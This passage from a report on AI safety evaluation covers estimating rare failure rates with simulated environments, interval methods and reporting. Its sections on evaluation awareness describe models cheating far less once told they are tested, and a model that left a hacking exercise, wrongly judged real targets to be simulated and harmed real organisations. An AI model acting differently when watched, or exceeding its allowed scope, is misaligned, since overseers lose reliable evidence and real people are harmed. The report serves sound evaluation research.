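The first factor mainly measures the effect of the simulated environment, because its conversations come from the same deployment. The second measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, because the environment is the same in both rates. These effects can partly cancel. For example, if the simulated environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low.

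Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the production software. They have since fixed this difference.

A developer can estimate the environment factor before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated failure rate with the real one. If the simulated rate is half the real rate, doubling the next model's forecast might correct it. But this assumes that the environment distorts both models' behavior equally, which could easily be wrong for a behavior like calculator hacking that depends on how a particular model uses a particular tool.

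Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The forecasts were less accurate, but in 64% of cases they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for deception and similar behaviors from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so the method may work less well for other companies' models, and nobody has validated it for agents.

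### Simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools depend on files, servers and accounts that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems would avoid this problem, but the model could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead tested using a language model to simulate the tools, on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

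They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat or adapt the real responses
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

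This is good evidence that a typical simulated session looks real, but weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model deletes files only after an error message that appears in 1 in 1,000 sessions. If the simulator never produces that message, the simulated failure rate will be zero, but the judge's score will hardly change. The researchers say that unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehavior, which is one reason they show the simulator the original session.

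A poor simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 382 simulated work tasks, such as assigning patients to rooms in an emergency department, using each of three language models as the simulator. The agents completed 67.9% of the tasks on average when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents, so being good at the tasks evidently doesn't make a model good at simulating them.

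In the emergency department task, GPT-5.2, acting as the simulator, invented two empty rooms. The agent moved a patient into one of them and failed, because the task required a different room that had just become free. In another task, the simulator left the only suitable specialist off a staff list. In a third, it rejected a product return because of a deadline that wasn't in its instructions. Each time, the agent acted reasonably on the information it had.

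The two better simulators agreed on which agent did better in 24 of 28 pairs. That may be enough to choose an agent, but it isn't enough to measure a rare failure, because false failures caused by the simulator could easily outnumber the real ones. A human reviewer may not notice them, because a room the simulator invented looks just like a real one in the transcript. The benchmark also measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they did harm. Only Gemini had been used to check that the tasks were solvable, which gave it an advantage as a simulator.

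### Two simulators with the same blind spot

An evaluator who distrusts one simulator might add a second and accept only the results on which both agree. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that control the lights in a real home, using a camera as the trusted measurement. The first simulator passed all 240 trials, but the camera showed that in 42 of them the light had not yet visibly changed at the time of the check, which could be as early as 0.05 seconds after the command. The light eventually reached the right state in every trial.

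Whether the simulator was wrong therefore depends on the definition of failure. If a failure is a light that never turns off, the simulator was right every time. If it is a light that is still on when the agent checks, the simulator missed all 42 failures. The delay hardly matters for a lamp, but it might for a heater.

The second simulator tested 160 of the same cases, and its result matched the first simulator's whenever both produced one. Accepting only cases that passed in both simulators reduced the share of visible failures from 18.8% to 17.5%. This small drop came from the 40 cases where the second simulator produced no result because it couldn't time the fastest checks, not from any failures it detected. Only the camera revealed the errors that the two simulators shared.

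Real measurements made some of the failures predictable. The researchers used physical trials to estimate the risk for different kinds of check, and these estimates beat a simpler baseline in all 11 later test sessions. In 7 of the last 8 sessions, though, a table of each device's past delays beat the estimates. In 200 trials at two other sites, the devices never reported the wrong state, because they report a change only after confirming it. The cameras there were too slow to check for brief visible failures. Researchers may therefore have to measure the gap between simulation and reality again for each new setting.

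### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
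| The model reasons about how its overseers will judge it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. Traditional tests are easy to recognize from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The first measure shows only that the model can recognize a test when asked, not that it was thinking about whether it was being tested while it worked.

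Newer models seem to suspect tests far more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2 because the tests were different.

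### When recognition changes behavior

A model can recognize every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. To see why the distinction matters, let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, q₁ its failure rate in those runs and q₀ its failure rate in the others. The test then measures

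a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

If q₁ equals q₀, it makes no difference whether a is 5% or 96%. If they differ, the result depends heavily on a.

There is some early evidence that models can behave very differently when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. This line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other environments designed to tempt models to cheat, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. The effect of the added line was measured in only one environment, and peralice describes the result as very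 tentative.

Suppose the hypothetical model responds in the same way, and its failure rate drops from 0.1% to 0.02% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of sandbox runs and almost never in real use, its failure rate in the sandbox will be about 0.023%, less than a quarter of its rate in real use.

Anthropic's figures don't show how large this effect is for its models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5, a review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. But cheema points out that the company gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

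Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't would not show how suspicion affects its behavior, because the tasks differ. A crude trap, for example, may be both easier to recognize and more tempting. Adding a cue that suggests a test to randomly chosen runs, as peralice did, avoids this problem. But if the model already suspects a test in 96% of runs, the cue can create suspicion in at most the other 4%. The evaluator would need to remove cues instead, perhaps by starting from real conversations.

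A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left its real internet access on. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its human targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

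So q₁ can be higher or lower than q₀, and an evaluator can't assume that a test always understates the failure rate. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating failures as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. In AISI's exercise, the model's targets were real.

### Errors that the sandbox shares

If the sandbox is wrong in the same way as the cheap probe, paired runs can't reveal the error. Let d be the failure rate in real use, b an error that the sandbox and the probe share, and c an error that only the probe makes. The sandbox then measures d + b on average, and the probe measures d + b + c. Adding the correction from prediction-powered inference to the probe's result gives

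(d + b + c) + { (d + b) − (d + b + c) } = d + b

The correction removes the probe's own error but not the shared error. In the example above, d is 0.1% and b is about −0.077%, so the corrected estimate would settle at 0.023%. More paired runs would only narrow the confidence interval around that figure until it excluded the real rate. Two-phase sampling and co-kriging have the same limitation because they also treat the sandbox result as correct.

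Close agreement between the probe and the sandbox is therefore not reassuring by itself. They will agree almost perfectly if the model recognizes both as tests and behaves well in both. Other shared errors may come from an incomplete system prompt, unrealistic files or a grader that misses the same failures in both. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so any kind of failure those graders can't detect would be missing from both the forecasts and the rates measured after release.

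Robot experiments like those of Badithela and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the expensive run takes place on the real robot, whereas an AI sandbox is still a simulation, however realistic it is.

To estimate a shared error, the evaluator needs a measurement that doesn't contain it. One option before release is to make the sandbox less recognizable and see how the failure rate changes. Suppose the hypothetical model suspects a test in 96% of runs in the original sandbox but only 50% in a second version. Its measured failure rate would rise from 0.023% to 0.06%, and extending a straight line through those two points to zero suspicion would give the correct rate of 0.1%. This works only if the changes to the sandbox affect failures solely through the model's suspicion. It is also expensive for rare failures. Reducing the relative standard error of the extrapolated rate to 50%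 would take about 11,500 runs of each version, or $1.15 million in total. For a behavior as common as the cheating in peralice's test, a few hundred runs might be enough.

The developer could also compare an earlier model's sandbox failure rate with its rate in real use. If the earlier model failed in 0.02% of sandbox runs and 0.05% of real tasks, multiplying the next model's sandbox rate by 2.5 would be a reasonable first correction. But if the next model recognizes tests more often, or reacts to them more strongly, the correction will be too small. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted so differently to the same line of text that a correction based on one would have been badly wrong for the other.

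The most direct evidence comes from real use. A developer can first release the model to a limited group of users, run a cheap grader on their sessions, and have people review a weighted sample of flagged and unflagged sessions, as in two-phase sampling. This requires no sandbox, and the sessions look less like a test. However, any failures the reviewers find will already have affected real users.

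## Stating the estimate and its uncertainty

Suppose the evaluator has finished the two-phase study, with 100,000 cheap probes followed by expensive runs on 301 flagged cases and 1,499 unflagged ones. Reviewers found 22 failures among the flagged cases and none among the unflagged ones, which is close to the most likely result. Flagged cases make up 1.079% of the population, so the estimated failure rate is 1.079% × 22/301, or 0.079%.

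The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.047% to 0.111%. Its upper end is much too low because the formula treats the failure rate of the unflagged group as exactly zero. If the true overall rate is 0.1%, an interval calculated this way will contain it in only about 80% of such studies and will fall below it in nearly all the others.

### Intervals for a handful of failures

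The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval is unreliable on small benchmarks. It has zero width when there are no failures and can include negative failure rates when there are only a few. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

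They warn against using the method with fewer than a few hundred data points, but even a few thousand can be too few when failures are rare. Their simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so most samples contained plenty of successes and failures. With 2,000 random runs and a failure rate of 0.1%, the usual interval contains the true rate in only about 86% of studies, mainly because it always misses the true rate when a study observes no failures.

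An exact binomial interval, also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance. A Bayesian interval instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the evaluator sees any data. If the prior is uniform, k failures in n runs turn it into a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that. For 2,000 random runs, the intervals are:

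| Failures | Usual interval | Exact interval | Bayesian interval, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.18% | 0.001% to 0.18% |
| 2 | −0.04% to 0.24% | 0.01% to 0.36% | 0.03% to 0.36% |
| 5 | 0.03% to 0.47% | 0.08% to 0.58% | 0.11% to 0.58% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian interval because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for a safety claim here, since the upper limits are almost the same.

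The prior can change the estimate a lot, though. A Beta(1, 2000) prior has the same effect as adding about 2,000 clean runs to the data. In the unflagged group, it would cut the 95% upper bound from 0.20% to 0.09% with no new runs. That might be reasonable if an earlier version of the model had passed 2,000 similar runs and the developer had changed little in the model since. The evaluator should state the prior and also report the result under a uniform prior.

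### Betting against a candidate rate

Binomial intervals work only for yes-or-no results with equal weights. For graded scores or weighted results, evaluators can use a betting-based interval, which requires only that every result lies between known limits. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the version that *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) describes as accumulating wealth in a game.

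To test whether the failure rate could be as high as v, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that it is lower. After each run, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(v − X)

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is v or higher, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore rule out any v at which it does.

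The largest allowed λ is 1/(1 − v). With that bet, n clean runs turn $1 into 1/(1 − v)^n dollars, which reaches $20 when (1 − v)^n is 0.05. This is the condition behind the rule of three, so the 1,499 clean runs again give an upper bound of 0.2%. But a single failure would have bankrupted the gambler. If the gambler bets half as much, a failure only halves their wealth, but the bound after 1,499 clean runs is 0.4%. Evaluators can average the wealth of several gamblers who make bets of different sizes. Badithela and colleagues used betting-based intervals for their robots, including a hedged version that reserves part of the allowed error for an interval from real trials alone.

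### Combining the two groups

The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 10.3% for flagged cases and 0.20% for unflagged ones. Multiplying each by its group's share of the population gives 0.11% and 0.20%, which add up to 0.31%. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the evaluator can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

The simplest remedy is to use a stricter bound for each group. If each bound holds with a probability of √0.95, or about 97.5%, both hold with a probability of 95%, and the total rises to 0.36%. The evaluator can lower this slightly, to 0.34%, by allowing a 4% chance of error in the unflagged group and 1% in the flagged group, but they have to choose this split before seeing the results.

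*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) studies this problem for election audits, in which people compare paper ballots with a machine's record of them. Nearly all the records are correct, but a few errors matter a lot. The paper shows that the standard method for such data, a stratified t-test, can reject a true hypothesis more often than its stated 5%.

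They also find that adding separate bounds is too cautious, because it allows for both groups to be at their worst at once. Their alternative assigns a gambler to each group and multiplies the gamblers' wealth. To rule out an overall rate, the evaluator checks every combination of group rates that would produce it. With two groups, the product reaches $20 when each gambler has $4.50, whereas separate bounds would require about $39 each. In the hypothetical study, well-chosen bets would lower the upper bound to about 0.28%.

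An evaluator who needs a bound for every group will need more runs. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a single interval for the overall average with one assembled from separate intervals for J equally common groups. In a simplified case with equal variances, the assembled interval is at least √J times as wide. With ten groups, such as ten kinds of task, matching the single interval's width would take at least ten times as many runs.

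### A bound that depends on the probe's sensitivity

If the evaluator had instead done 2,000 random runs and found the expected two failures, the 95% upper bound would have been 0.31%. The cheap probes reduced the relative standard error from 71% to 40% but barely changed the upper bound. They can't lower the bound much because most of it comes from the cases they didn't flag, where the only evidence is 1,499 clean runs. Reducing the bound for that group to 0.05% would take about 6,000 clean runs, which would cost $300,000.

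An assumption about the probe can lower the bound for free. If the probe catches at least a share s of all failures, the overall rate is at most the rate of flagged failures divided by s:

| Assumed minimum sensitivity | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34% |
| 50% | 0.22% |
| 80% | 0.14% |
| 95% | 0.12% |

The lower bounds in this table depend entirely on the assumed sensitivity, which the study can't confirm. The 1,499 clean runs are compatible with a sensitivity as low as about 29%. If the true sensitivity were 40%, the failure rate would be about 0.2%, well above the bound calculated for 80%.

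Evidence from known failures could support the assumption. If the probe caught 40 out of 50 known failures, its sensitivity on failures like those would be at least 66%, and the combined upper bound would be 0.18%. The evaluator would then assume that the model's remaining failures are as easy to detect as the known ones.

A fair statement of the result might read:

> On tasks drawn from the stated population, the model's estimated failure rate in the sandbox is 0.08%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.34%. Reviewers found 22 failures in 301 flagged cases and none in 1,499 unflagged cases. If the probe catches at least half of all failures, the upper bound is 0.22%, but we have too few runs to confirm that it does.

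These bounds also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the unflagged runs came from 150 sandboxes with ten tasks in each, and results within a sandbox had a correlation of 0.1. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between sandboxes, would raise the upper bound for unflagged runs from 0.20% to about 0.29%.

### The evidential ceiling

An upper bound gives the highest rate that is compatible with the data. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the failure rate is either an unacceptable p or an acceptable r × p, where r is less than 1. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds in favor of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

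Λ = { (1 − p) / (1 − rp) }^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

Kaur calls the most that a clean result can shift these odds toward safety, within a given testing budget, its evidential ceiling. (Kaur measures it on a logarithmic scale.) To multiply the odds by τ or less, the evaluator needs about

n = −ln τ / { p(1 − r) }

clean tests. With 2,000 clean runs, p = 0.1% and r = 0.5, Λ is about 0.37. Someone who began with even odds should still see a 27% chance that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%.

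The rule of three is the special case in which the acceptable rate is zero and τ is 0.05. The formula then reduces to n = 3/p, which gives 3,000 clean runs for a rate of 0.1%. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% is harder, because a model with the lower rate will also fail occasionally. After 3,000 clean runs, Λ would be 0.22, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 6,000 clean runs in total.

The threshold τ should depend on the stakes. Kaur derives it as 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds that the model is unsafe before testing. If L is 100 and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. For a failure rate of 0.1%, meeting this threshold requires 9,204 clean runs, which would cost the hypothetical evaluator about $460,000.

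Kaur applied this reasoning to eight evaluation suites, including these five:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 0.1% | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 78% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 12% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. None is large enough for this to hold at a failure rate of 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the largest suite has only a 59% chance of detecting the difference.

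Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit is a calculation about sample sizes. XSTest mainly measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither directly measures how often a model produces harmful output.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. For 520 prompts, a clean result is the stronger evidence if p is above about 0.13%, and a single failure is stronger below that. But above about 0.27%, a single failure also favors the safer hypothesis, because the more dangerous model would probably have failed more than once. Kaur's main example, in which a clean result outweighs one failure at a rate of 1%, therefore compares two results that both favor the safer hypothesis.

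Kaur calculates that with a limit of 100,000 tests, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 70,000. This limit is an assumption about budgets, and OpenAI analyzed 13 times as many conversations for its forecasts. A more selective test can also increase how much a clean result shifts the odds. If the probe's sensitivity really is 80%, finding no failures in 301 flagged cases would reduce the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by a factor of more than 80,000. If the model's failures are a kind the probe never flags, the same result would leave those odds unchanged.

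The same reasoning applies to human red-teaming. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, one failure would reduce those odds by only a third. Developers therefore need to know how often a campaign succeeds against both kinds of model. They also have to count a campaign as one test, however many prompts the red-teamers try, because each attempt builds on the last.

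### When to stop

All of these calculations, except the betting-based ones, assume that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance and analyzed the results once. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*, credit the statistician Klim McPherson with making clear to doctors the danger of testing data repeatedly as they accumulate. He showed that ten such tests raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to nearly 20%. Requiring a p-value below 1.07% in each of the ten tests brings the overall chance back to 5%.

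Checking results repeatedly as they come in raises the chance of an error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly ranked one model above another at some point in 30–51% of simulations.

When failures are rare, evaluators may be tempted to keep testing until the upper bound looks good, but this makes a 95% bound wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.1%, and an evaluator recalculates the exact 95% upper bound after every run, planning to stop once it falls below 0.1%. The bound falls below 0.1% after about 3,000 runs if there have been no failures, about 4,700 if there has been one, and about 6,300 if there have been two. An evaluator who continues for up to about 9,200 runs will wrongly report a rate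 below 0.1% in about 12% of studies.

Betting-based bounds avoid this because the 5% limit applies to the gambler's wealth at every point in the study, so the evaluator can check after each run and stop at any time. The drawback is that allowing for a failure takes more runs. A gambler who makes the largest bet can reach $20 after 3,000 clean runs but cannot recover from a failure. Betting half as much leaves money to continue after a failure, but reaching $20 then takes 6,000 clean runs.

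Some methods that allow continuous checking are far too weak for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule for deciding whether a model's error rate on a prompt is below a chosen tolerance. After n samples, the margin of error with 95% confidence is

√{ ln(2 log₂(2n) / 0.05) / (2n) }

The margin is the same whether the model fails half the time or never. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points takes about 3.4 million samples, even if the model fails on none of them.

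*CELEUS* (2026) combines betting-based intervals with cheap scores and unequal sampling, and stops when the interval is narrow enough. On language-model benchmarks, it needed 54–62% fewer evaluated cases than other methods. It estimates the failure rate in a fixed pool of cases, then widens the interval to cover the population the pool came from. For a pool of 100,000 cases and a 2.5% chance of error in this step, the interval grows by 0.47 percentage points on each side, nearly five times the hypothetical failure rate. An evaluator could use the method to report the rate in the pool, but would need a tighter correction to give a useful estimate of a rare failure rate in the population.

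### What to report

In nine documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents reported how correlated the results of related tests were. The unit being counted can also be unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports problems on 4 of 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times. Readers can't work out the share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful, and that share is closer to what users would experience.

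A report on the hypothetical study could include:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Source and dates of the tasks, exclusions, and whether the unit is a turn, task or conversation |
| Model and setting | Model version, system prompt, tools and definition of failure |
| Costs | $10,000 for probes and $90,000 for expensive runs |
| Cheap probes | 100,000 cases, of which 1,079 were flagged |
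| Paired runs | 301 flagged and 1,499 unflagged |
| Failures in each group | 22 flagged and 0 unflagged |
| Weights | 3.6 cases per flagged run and 66 per unflagged run |
| Effective sample size | About 1,530 |
| Estimate and upper bound | 0.08% and 0.34%, with the method and the split of allowed error |
| Stopping rule | 1,800 runs, fixed in advance, with one analysis |
| Untested assumptions | Independent runs, accurate reviewers, and the same behavior in the sandbox as in real use |
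| Frozen forecast | Predicted rate in real use, date filed and scoring rule |

The evaluator should report the number of failures in each group beside the effective sample size, which doesn't depend on how many failures the reviewers found. The evaluator should also keep enough detail for someone else to recalculate the result. For every daily estimate, Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items and their weights, the labels, the versions of the model and prompt that produced the labels, and the cost.

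Before release, the evaluator should file the forecast along with the code and grading instructions, as OpenAI did for its ChatGPT forecasts. After release, they can measure the rate in a random sample of real sessions, using the same definition of failure, and score the forecast against a simple baseline such as the previous model's rate. A single forecast is weak evidence about the method, but across 20 kinds of failure, about 19 of the 95% upper bounds should hold. If many more than one of the measured rates clearly exceed their bounds, the untested assumptions are the likely cause, since the bounds already allow for chance.
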